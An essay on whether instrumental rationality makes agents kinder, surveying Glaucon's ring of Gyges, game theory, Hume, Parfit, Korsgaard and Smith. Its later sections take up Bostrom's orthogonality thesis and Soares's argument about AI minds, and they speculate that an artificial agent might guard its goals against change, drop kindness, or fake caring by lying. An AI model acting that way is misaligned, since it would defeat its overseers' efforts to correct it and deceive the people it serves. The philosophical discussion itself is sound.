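# Does Rationality Make Agents Nicer? Self-Interest, Shared Values and Convergence on Humane Conduct

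## What the question asks

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who reasons well will also treat other people well. Part of the disagreement is about whether becoming more rational would make someone kinder or only better at getting whatever they already wanted. The rest is about whether rational agents who want quite different things would still come to treat one another decently.

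The best-known early statement of the problem is the story of Gyges, which Glaucon tells in Plato's *The Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. He gets himself included among the messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He predicts that the two would end up acting alike, since nobody would leave other people's goods alone if he could take them safely. Glaucon's prediction rests on his account of where justice comes from. He holds that the best thing is to do wrong and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. Most people can't secure the best or be sure of avoiding the worst, so they settle for laws against wronging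 one another. A man strong enough to do without this agreement, he says, would be mad to accept it.

Glaucon does not believe this himself. He wants Socrates to refute it, and Socrates spends much of the rest of Plato's dialogue trying. Glaucon also sets the terms for a fair test of whether the just or the unjust man is happier. The unjust man must have a perfect reputation for justice, and the just man must be thought the worst of men until he dies, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the just man loved justice or the honours that come with it.

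The story mixes a prediction about what people would do with a judgement that they would be fools to do anything else. (Glaucon says onlookers would privately think a ring-owner who never used it "a most wretched idiot".) Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on the prediction. In a dictator game, one participant receives a sum, say $10, and decides alone how much of it to give to another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* cites two meta-analyses, from 2011 and 2022, in which the average gift was about 28 and 30 per cent of the money. So Glaucon was wrong about a good many people, at least for small sums. But Jason Dana and his colleagues also let dictators leave with $9, in which case the other person would never learn that there had been a game. Eleven of 40 left, as did 43 per cent in a repeat of the study. Someone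 who cared only about money would have stayed and kept the $10, and someone who cared how the other person fared would have stayed and shared it. Leaving makes sense for someone who minds being thought selfish. Some of the generosity in these games is therefore an effort to keep up appearances, as Glaucon described, though in the first study most dictators stayed and gave something.

None of this tells us whether the givers were reasoning well.

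### Rationality, niceness and restraint

Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to whatever one ultimately wants. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps toward quitting. Her rationality in this sense depends on how well her means fit her end, and the end is taken as given. A person's final values are the ends she wants for their own sake. Money is rarely a final value, but a child's happiness often is, and revenge is one for some people.

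*Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example that shows how little this notion requires. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war. He knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient to start it, and he forms that intention. His desires, beliefs and intentions fit together perfectly. Philosophers who think that what we ought to do depends on our strongest desires must say that he ought to go ahead. Those who think it depends on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires can disagree, but even they may grant that he is coherent. Much of the argument about the ring is the same argument. If rationality in action is only instrumental rationality, then someone whose ends are best served by a wrong act makes no rational mistake in doing it.

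Some writers use "rational" more broadly. In Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich includes "adopting appropriate goals" among our rational capacities. If "appropriate" means morally decent, rational agents are decent by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. This report therefore uses "rational" in the narrow, instrumental sense unless the context makes another meaning clear.

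"Nicer" also needs defining, because good behaviour has several sources. Niceness is a standing disposition to help others and avoid hurting them, even at some loss to oneself. Restraint is forgoing a gain that would come at another's expense, whatever the motive. A ring-owner who leaves the market stalls alone because he is fond of the stallholders is nice, while one who does so because he suspects that the ring might fail shows only restraint. The stallholders keep their goods in both cases, but the second man may steal from them if he comes to trust his ring. Humane conduct is treating others, including the weak, with both restraint and some concern, again whatever the motive.

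### Rationality and intelligence

People often use "rational" and "intelligent" interchangeably. Psychologists who separate the two treat intelligence as a capacity, with components such as working memory and speed of perception. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, treat rationality as the broader notion, which requires acting in the way that best achieves one's goals and holding beliefs that match the world. Intelligence helps with both, and so do habits such as gathering information before making up one's mind.

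A well-known puzzle shows the difference between having a capacity and using it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is five cents. Many people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, note that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, although the sum is easy and they were capable of solving it.

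Researchers dispute how closely intelligence and rationality are related, and the answer depends heavily on the test. Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They find almost no relation between intelligence and myside bias, the habit of judging evidence to favour one's own opinions. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues tested 331 people, used statistical methods that reduce the effect of measurement error, and found a correlation of .54.

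Critics think even that is too low. Ritchie (2017) points out that scores on the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, the large test that Stanovich's own group built, correlate at .695 with a short set of IQ-type tests, which therefore account for nearly half of the variation in the scores. Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh goes further. In *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025), he describes data from 1,570 twins in which a single general ability explained performance on both kinds of test, and concludes that a rationality test is "a great little IQ test". However, his only measure of rationality was a handful of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and it is not surprising if short puzzles with one right answer behave like an IQ test.

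In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) used a measure closer to the philosophers' notion of rationality. They asked 256 people to make 25 choices, each dividing points between two accounts at a different rate of exchange. Participants knew that either account was equally likely to pay out. The researchers scored how closely each person's choices followed one consistent set of preferences, with a penalty for choices that were plainly worse than an available alternative. The scores correlated only mildly with intelligence. Intelligence is therefore some evidence of rationality, but much better evidence on some measures than on others.

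People also disagree about what the word "intelligence" covers. Baron, in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, defines it to include any general trait that helps people achieve their rational goals, whatever those goals are, so good habits of thought are part of intelligence. But neither side of the dispute assesses whether the goals are good. A participant would score the same on the 25 choices whether they planned to spend the winnings on poison or give them to a hospital.

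### Four claims that need separating

When people say that rationality leads to good behaviour, they may have any of these in mind:

1. An agent who acts immorally is thereby irrational.
2. Restraint usually pays, even for an agent who cares about nobody else.
3. More rational agents are in fact nicer than less rational ones.
4. Rational agents with different final values would converge.

Each claim needs a different kind of support. Whether wrongdoing is a failure of reason depends on what reason requires, which data on crimes and punishments can't settle. Whether restraint benefits the agent depends on circumstances such as who finds out, whether the parties will meet again, and how hard the victim can hit back. Whether more rational agents are nicer is an empirical question about a particular population. It might be true of humans because, for example, the same upbringing improves both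 their reasoning and their manners, in which case it would tell us little about agents that came about in some other way. The claim that more rational agents are nicer is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, because some of those combinations could be possible but rare.

Restraint can generally benefit an agent without making immorality irrational. Suppose a grocer cares only about profit. Giving short weight would earn her a few coins a day, but she would lose the shop once word got round, so she gives honest weight for years. Then a traveller comes in who cannot read the scale, is leaving the country that evening and has nobody to tell. She cheats him. This is wrong, but she has made no error about means and ends, and the fact that honesty is generally profitable gives her no reason to be honest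 in this case. Immorality could also be irrational even where restraint brings no benefit. Glaucon's just man is despised until he dies and gets nothing for his restraint, but a philosopher who holds that injustice is contrary to reason will say he was still right to be just.

The claim about convergence contains two claims. Convergence of values means that agents come to want the same things for their own sake. Convergence of conduct means that they come to behave alike while still wanting different things. A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) can illustrate the difference. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. If each gives the other their cap, they have done the same thing and both are better off, but their tastes in colour are no closer. There would have been no point in swapping if their tastes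 had converged.

Agents can come to behave alike without behaving humanely. Glaucon's two ring-owners start with different characters, but both end up stealing. Anyone who hopes that rational agents will settle on treating one another decently therefore has to show both that their conduct would converge and that it would be decent.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Even Bill and Rose may fail to swap caps if each must decide separately whether to hand one over. Both would rather have two caps than one, and each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does. If both act on this, they don't swap, although both wanted to.

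Their predicament is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain the game. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, where each can confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

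Studies of the game usually use points, where more is better. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell of the table, Row's points come first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does not know what Column will do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so Row should defect. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs and should defect as well. They finish with 1 point each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

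Recognizing this trap does not get the players out of it. A player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0 if both were defecting, and rises from 3 to 5 if both were cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by switching alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player need only know his own payoffs. The argument does not require either player to think badly of the other or to know anything about the other's mind.

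A prisoner's dilemma does not require selfish players, because the points stand for whatever each player wants. Two charities, one devoted to curing blindness and one to feeding the hungry, might compete for the same donors. Each would raise more by running an expensive campaign whatever the other did, but if both run one, much of the money goes on advertising and both causes end up worse off than if neither had. The directors may be entirely unselfish and still face the dilemma, because each cares about a different cause. If a director cared enough about the rival cause, they would rank the four outcomes differently, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

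The argument depends on the players meeting only once, with no way to commit themselves beforehand and no later round in which to reward or punish each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that how sensible people play a hundred linked rounds is no evidence that defecting in a single round would be irrational.

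## The view that rationality serves any goal

The analysis of the prisoner's dilemma takes what the players want as given. Many philosophers and economists think all practical reasoning works this way, and that we can use it to find out how to get what we want but not what to want in the first place. If they are right, becoming more rational would make people better at getting what they want, whether they are kind or cruel.

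### Hume on reason and the passions

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is the slave of the passions. As Derek Parfit reconstructs the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Hume thought that reasoning deals only with beliefs, and so with truth and falsity. A desire is neither true nor false, so on this view it can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief.

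Suppose a man wants to drink from a bottle because he thinks it holds water, but it holds paraffin. Once he learns this, he no longer wants to drink from it. Another man wants to poison his neighbour, and he knows that the bottle holds paraffin and what paraffin does. He has no false belief to correct, so we can only appeal to something else he wants, such as staying out of prison. Hume accepted even the most extreme consequence, that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger need not be going against reason.

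Hume thought that most people feel for others and that morality grows out of this feeling, though he also worried about the "sensible knave" who keeps the rules except when cheating is safe. He held that reason alone cannot produce concern for others. If a person lacks it, no argument will supply it unless the argument starts from something the person already cares about.

Some of Hume's successors ask a little more of a rational agent. On what Parfit calls the Deliberative Theory, we have most reason to do what would best achieve the things we would want if we knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. This accounts for much moral improvement. A man who hates foreigners because he believes they spread disease may stop hating them when he learns that they don't. But any desire that remains after such deliberation still gives a reason to act, and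 Parfit asks about someone who, knowing everything and thinking clearly, still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger. A defender could say that such a person can't be thinking clearly, but this either assumes a judgement about which desires are acceptable, if it is true by definition, or is a prediction about people that might turn out false.

### What the axioms of rational choice leave open

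The standard mathematical theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, fits Hume's picture well. It consists of four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
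- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and X to a coin toss between B and X, whatever X is.

If an agent meets all four conditions, we can assign a number (a utility) to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome's utility weighted by its probability.

Imagine Kay and Carl each come across a stranger whose leg is stuck under a fallen shelf. Each could free him, walk past, or press on the shelf to torment him. Kay most wants to free him and least wants to torment him. Carl has the opposite ranking.

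| Condition | Kay | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ranks every pair of options | Ranks every pair of options |
| Transitivity | Prefers freeing to walking past, walking past to tormenting, and freeing to tormenting | Prefers tormenting to walking past, walking past to freeing, and tormenting to freeing |
| Continuity | Finds walking past exactly as good as an 80% chance of freeing him and a 20% chance of tormenting him | Finds walking past exactly as good as the same gamble |
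| Independence | Prefers a coin toss between freeing him and winning a hat to one between walking past and winning a hat | Prefers a coin toss between tormenting him and winning a hat to one between walking past and winning a hat |

Kay's utilities could be 1 for freeing the stranger, 0.8 for walking past and 0 for tormenting him. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 to her, the same as walking past. Carl's could be 0, 0.2 and 1, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to him, again the same as walking past. Each of Carl's numbers is 1 minus Kay's. Reversing any set of preferences that meets the four conditions produces another set that meets them, so the theory can't favour kindness over cruelty.

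The view does rule out some combinations of preferences. Parfit gives the example of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose that Kay, who visits lonely people at weekends, would rather visit Ann than Ben, Ben than Cai, and Cai than Ann, and would pay a pound each time to switch to someone she prefers. Starting with Ann, she pays to switch to Cai, then to Ben, then back to Ann, and ends up three pounds poorer and visiting the same person. Unlike Carl, Kay has broken the rules of rational choice.

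Philosophers apply the idea of coherence to beliefs and intentions as well as preferences, but this doesn't rule out Carl's cruelty to the stranger. According to *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world together. Carl's attitudes are coherent in this sense, because his belief that the leg is stuck, his intention to press on the shelf and his desire for the stranger to scream could all fit the world at once.

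The line between consistency and content is less sharp than it looks in the mathematics. Kay could defend her circle of preferences by saying that visiting Ann when she might have visited Ben is a different option from visiting Ann when she might have visited Cai. If she may draw any distinction she likes, nobody can show that she is inconsistent. To criticize her, we have to say that this distinction isn't worth caring about, which is a judgement about the content of her preferences. But a rule against caring about trifles would not make Carl irrational, because whether a man is screaming is not a trifle.

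### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented a grander version of Carl, the "ideally coherent Caligula", whom Sharon Street later discussed. This imaginary namesake of the Roman emperor wants above all to torture people. He knows all the relevant facts, and his beliefs and desires are all consistent with one another.

It is hard to say where the tyrant's reasoning goes wrong. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and their suffering is his goal. If we pointed out that he hates pain himself and that his victims' pain is no different, he would agree, but he has never held that pain is bad wherever it occurs. He holds that he should avoid his own pain and cause other people's, and he can do both. Warning him that tyrants get assassinated only gives him advice about means, which he could follow by hiring better guards.

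Sharon Street argues that what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent already values and on what follows from those values, given the facts. Philosophers call this view Humean constructivism. Street accepts an implication that most people want to avoid, which is that a Caligula who values torture has reason to torture people, though she thinks the rest of us have good reason to lock him up because we value other things. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard disagree with her because they think that anyone who reasons about what to do must already accept some moral principles.

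The Caligula example doesn't settle the matter, because Gibbard and Street stipulate that he makes no mistake. Someone who thinks that other people's agony gives everyone a reason not to cause it will reply that Caligula is making a mistake by overlooking this reason. But this reply needs independent support for the claim that a desire can be mistaken even when it isn't based on a false belief.

### Parfit and the man who ignores Tuesdays

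Parfit tried to supply those grounds. He thought Hume had too narrow an idea of reasoning. We have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be open to criticism simply because it gives no reason to act. He did not think this applied to likes and dislikes. He loved cold showers and other people hate them, but nobody is being irrational. He thought preferences between one pain and another, however, could plausibly be called irrational.

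Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels it. He also knows that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar, and he has no superstition about it. He therefore passes Hume's test. Yet his only ground for preferring agony to mild pain is that the agony will fall on a Tuesday, and Parfit says that this is no reason at all.

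Parfit knew the case was bizarre, so he set it beside a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Many real people care less about pain the further off it is, and his attitude is a cruder form of theirs. Parfit also imagined a man who gives generously to the victims of any fire or flood within a mile of his home and nothing to victims a quarter of a mile beyond that. Both men draw an arbitrary line and care less about what lies beyond it.

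If Parfit is right about even one of these people, some preferences are irrational in themselves and Hume's general claim is false. But that would not show that Caligula is irrational, because he draws no arbitrary lines. He would gladly torture anyone, at any distance and on any day. He therefore passes a test for arbitrariness that the man with the one-mile limit fails, even though that man is generous to his neighbours. Parfit wrote that having no concern for others is "deplorable" but "may not be irrational". Caligula is worse than unconcerned, since he wants others to suffer, and Parfit also held that it is irrational to want what is worth avoiding. But that principle applies to Caligula only if other people's pain is worth avoiding from his point of view as well as from theirs, which would have to be shown first. In 1984 Parfit left open whether reason requires us to care about other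 people's needs.

Street answered Parfit in a 2009 paper defending the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical post on a philosophy blog, summarizes her reply. She offers two ways of imagining him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked the operation and tries to undo what he arranged on Monday, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. In the second, he remains indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street calls this version Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. When we picture Indy in detail, he seems strange but no longer irrational.

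The blog post objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so his preference is the ordinary one for having pain when it won't make him suffer. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. To isolate the attitude Parfit had in mind, the post describes a machine that produces the experiences. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit's man.

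This is a good reply to Indy, but Parfit described a different man, who cares about his pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. His preferences therefore change at midnight, and Street's argument is stronger in his case, because we can find fault with him without judging any of his desires. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. His problem seems much like Kay's, except that it is spread over two days. Someone who follows Hume can say that we find him irrational only because of this conflict, while someone who follows Parfit will say that the plan was already foolish on Monday, whatever he did later. Neither can prove the other wrong, because they disagree about what kind of thing can be a mistake.

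### The orthogonality thesis

For some purposes we don't need to settle this question. The man who ignores Tuesdays will book the painful operation whether or not philosophers call him irrational, and he may plan skillfully to get it. Nick Bostrom makes this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis. He framed the thesis in terms of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, which is close to what instrumental rationality means here. He chose this term over "rationality" because some philosophers, including Parfit, use "rationality" to mean more than that.

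Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a mind could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. His examples of artificial minds include one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

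Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his argument doesn't require Hume to be right. Suppose Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can move people to act without any desire. An agent might still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form them. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, grasping them might take some ability other than skill at planning.

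Critics complain that people often treat the orthogonality thesis, a modest claim about which minds are possible, as something stronger. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that share the name. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance that highly intelligent machines will have goals that are bad for us. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so we can't infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which encourages the strongest reading. In an informal poll that the post reports, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers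 about what is possible. These samples are tiny, and some respondents may have misunderstood the first question, but the results suggest that people were using one name for different claims.

A seven-foot jockey is possible, but height is still a very good guide to who rides racehorses. In the same way, every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible while most intelligent agents turned out to be kind, or most turned out to be cruel. People who read the thesis in the strongest way sometimes add that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with human life, and conclude that a highly intelligent machine would almost certainly be dangerous. This would follow if something picked the machine's goals at random from all the possible ones. But the goals of any actual mind come from somewhere, whether from evolution, upbringing or design, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality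 theses* lists several ways in which a mind's origins might tie intelligence to particular goals. Engineers mostly want their machines to be friendly, for example. It might also be very hard to understand social behaviour without having some real sense of social responsibility. The post does not estimate how likely any of this is. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and rejects the thesis in its practical form.)

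The thesis has some practical relevance, though the post concludes that, properly understood, it has almost none. If even one rational Caligula is possible, nobody can infer from a stranger's cleverness alone that he is kind. But we can't use the thesis to judge how worried to be about clever strangers in general.

### Would kindness be rare?

In *Niceness Is Unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers how likely artificial minds are to become kind. He is replying to people who hope this might happen in roughly the way it did for humans. They point out that no mind starts out fully formed. They argue that if others reward a young mind for getting along with them and punish it for crossing them, caring about them may be one of the easier ways for it to succeed.

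They offer sociopathy as evidence. If people with no concern for others had more surviving children and passed the trait on, nearly everyone would eventually be a sociopath. This has not happened. They suggest this is because people are good at spotting cheats and those who want to make deals but don't care about their partners. Such people lose out, so people benefit from caring in a way that others can check.

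Soares answers that kindness was only one way to form alliances and win trust. Kindness spread among our ancestors because it helped them leave more descendants, presumably by making both easier. A long record of honesty might also win trust, as might having a mind that others can read or merging completely with one's allies.

Of these substitutes, a readable mind protects people better than a reputation does. A reputation works only where others will hear about what happened, so it would not restrain someone with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it, so it makes keeping its promises one of its final goals and lets others verify the change. This agent would keep its word even when nobody was watching, but it could still let a stranger drown if it had never promised to help. So Soares is right that agents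 can solve the problem of trust without becoming kind.

Even if agents could cooperate through reputation and promises without being kind, it doesn't follow that they usually would. Humans could do both, and they became kind anyway. The example of sociopathy also supports each side less than it might seem to. Human sociopaths have to fake feelings in front of people with a lifetime's practice at reading faces, and the easiest way for a human to seem caring may be to care. An agent that was better at lying might not need to care. Sociopathy also hasn't died out. Perhaps it benefits sociopaths as long as it is rare, since people who seldom meet a cheat have little reason to be on their guard. In that case, people's ability to detect cheats limits how many there are, but being one can still be an advantage.

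Soares's other reasons concern how human kindness works. It has many settings, such as how far we adopt another person's aims as our own, how long our patience lasts, which kinds of cheating we notice, and what separates tolerating someone from befriending them. He argues that our settings depend on the details of our ancestors' lives and brains, and that we probably wouldn't recognize a mind with very different settings as nice. Whether he is right depends on how much variation the word "nice" allows. Some settings matter far more than others. A creature that forgave three insults where we forgive ten could still be nice, but one that was kind only to those who could read its mind would not be kind to us.

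Soares also suggests that empathy may be a by-product of how human brains are built. It would be efficient for a brain to understand other people with the same machinery it uses to understand itself. If ours do this, imagining someone else's pain could easily set off something like pain in us. A mind with separate machinery could predict exactly how much a blow would hurt and feel nothing. The example of Caligula shows that this combination is coherent, and Soares describes one way it might come about. He offers the hypothesis about brains only as plausible. The opposite suggestion, that nobody can model social life well without some real social feeling, is no better supported.

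His last reason is that a mind might reason its way out of kindness. Suppose it is kind to people it can see and indifferent to people it can't, and notices the inconsistency. It could remove the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by giving kindness up. Or it might study game theory, decide that kindness was only ever a tool for winning allies, and replace it with another that works as well. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that this would be common. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to protect them from change. Someone who wants her friends to flourish for their own sake won't stop wanting it when she discovers that she could maintain her alliances without it. Caligula would protect his cruelty for the same reason. Soares's argument therefore applies best to a mind whose kindness is patchy or half-formed,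 which is the kind he expects training to produce. Even then, reflection need not make the mind worse. One of Soares's examples is a person who greatly enjoys sneering at rival groups but has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over, and stops.

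## The view that reasoning well leads to moral concern

The person in Soares's example who gives up sneering at rival groups already had a slight doubt about it, and Hume thought reasoning needed a starting point of this kind. Someone who thinks that good reasoning leads to moral concern can accept Hume's point. Some philosophers try to show that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to something from which concern for others follows, so that even Caligula has the starting point he needs. They use "rational" in a broader sense than the instrumental one.

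### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known modern argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). By "humanity" she means the capacity to reflect on one's desires and choose one's own ends. In outline, she argues as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To go ahead, they need a reason.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, which are the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a nurse or somebody's friend.
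3. A nurse can resign, so she doesn't need that particular identity. But she needs some identity or other, because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons.
4. When she treats her work as giving her reasons, she is therefore also treating her own humanity as valuable, since her humanity is what makes it important for her to have such a role at all.
5. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives her reasons, it gives other people reasons too, and theirs gives reasons to her.
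6. So anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone.

Korsgaard's argument depends heavily on the claim that reasons are not private. She supports this claim by pointing out how hard it is to hear another person's words as mere noise. If someone calls your name, you stop, and if someone begs you to stop hurting them, you understand that they are giving you a reason. But a chess player also understands that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, and this gives her no reason to let him. Similarly, a torturer could understand that his victim has a reason to beg him to stop, without this giving him a reason to stop.

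In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) raised an objection that applies even if every step of Korsgaard's argument works. He argued against constitutivism, the view that we can derive what people ought to do from what it takes to be an agent. Suppose we tell someone that he doesn't count as an agent unless he values humanity. He can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without the feature we said agency requires. Philosophers often compare this to chess, whose rules determine what counts as playing it but don't give anyone a reason to play it instead of a slightly different game. If we tell the shmagent that he ought to be an agent, we have to support that "ought" with something other than the nature of agency.

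Constitutivists often reply that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess, because a man who demands a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which makes him an agent. This is a good answer to someone who thinks he has opted out, but it isn't clear why being unable to opt out should matter. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day can't opt out either, and he may still have no reason to care about winning.

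Other defenders think the shmagent's demand is misplaced. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. A father, for example, has reasons to feed his child whether or not he had a reason to become a father. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority, and so have overestimated the objection's importance.

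If replies like these succeed, constitutivism remains viable, but Korsgaard would still have to show that valuing other people's humanity is part of agency. Caligula sets goals, makes plans and carries them out, which seems to be enough to make him very dangerous, whether or not he is strictly an agent.

### Smith on what fully rational agents would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith looked at where reasoning would end up rather than at what it presupposes. His argument was roughly this:

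1. A person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of herself would want her to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and her desires form a coherent, unified set.
2. Reasons can't depend on something arbitrary, such as which desires a person happened to start with.
3. So there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would come to want the same things in the same circumstances.
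4. Moral argument does tend to bring people into agreement. The best explanation is that they are converging on moral truths that aren't obvious.
5. We can therefore have some confidence that the desires of fully rational agents would converge.

Smith didn't expect everyone to have the same tastes. He preferred beer to wine, but thought a fully rational wine drinker could still agree with him about reasons. They would only need to agree that people who like wine have a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine, and that people who like beer have a reason to go elsewhere.

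Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this deals well with tastes but doesn't extend to ideals. He borrows the distinction from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For Smith to be right, fully rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and share all the same ideals, including non-moral ones. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stopped caring how they look, while others treat fashion as a matter of taste, and Smith needs this difference to disappear as well.

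Sobel also finds it hard to believe that reasons depend on universal agreement. If fully rational agents turned out to disagree, Smith would have to say that nobody has any reason to avoid pain, or to choose the ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. Smith thinks a desire loses its authority if a person could have been rational without it. But Hume's followers think reasons come from such desires, and Smith can't assume they are wrong.

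Smith's evidence that moral argument produces agreement bears most directly on whether reasoning makes people better. Sobel replies that many of the arguments that won people over in the past were full of factual and logical mistakes. Others persuaded people who were in no position to object or who already shared the speaker's moral education and vocabulary, and a great many relied on religious authority. To support Smith, we would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

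A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, those we can justify without observation, as in mathematics. We might define a priori truths as whatever everyone would believe after making their initial beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The post claims that we have just as much reason to expect desires to converge through this process as we do beliefs. However, mathematicians, unlike moral philosophers, have the kind of record that Sobel asks for. People of every religion and political party accept the same proofs once they have followed them.

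Smith has since given up the argument. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains that it needed every possible rational being to agree, not just all actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and the moral facts would be different in a world where everyone wanted something else. Smith had no way of showing that all possible rational beings would agree.

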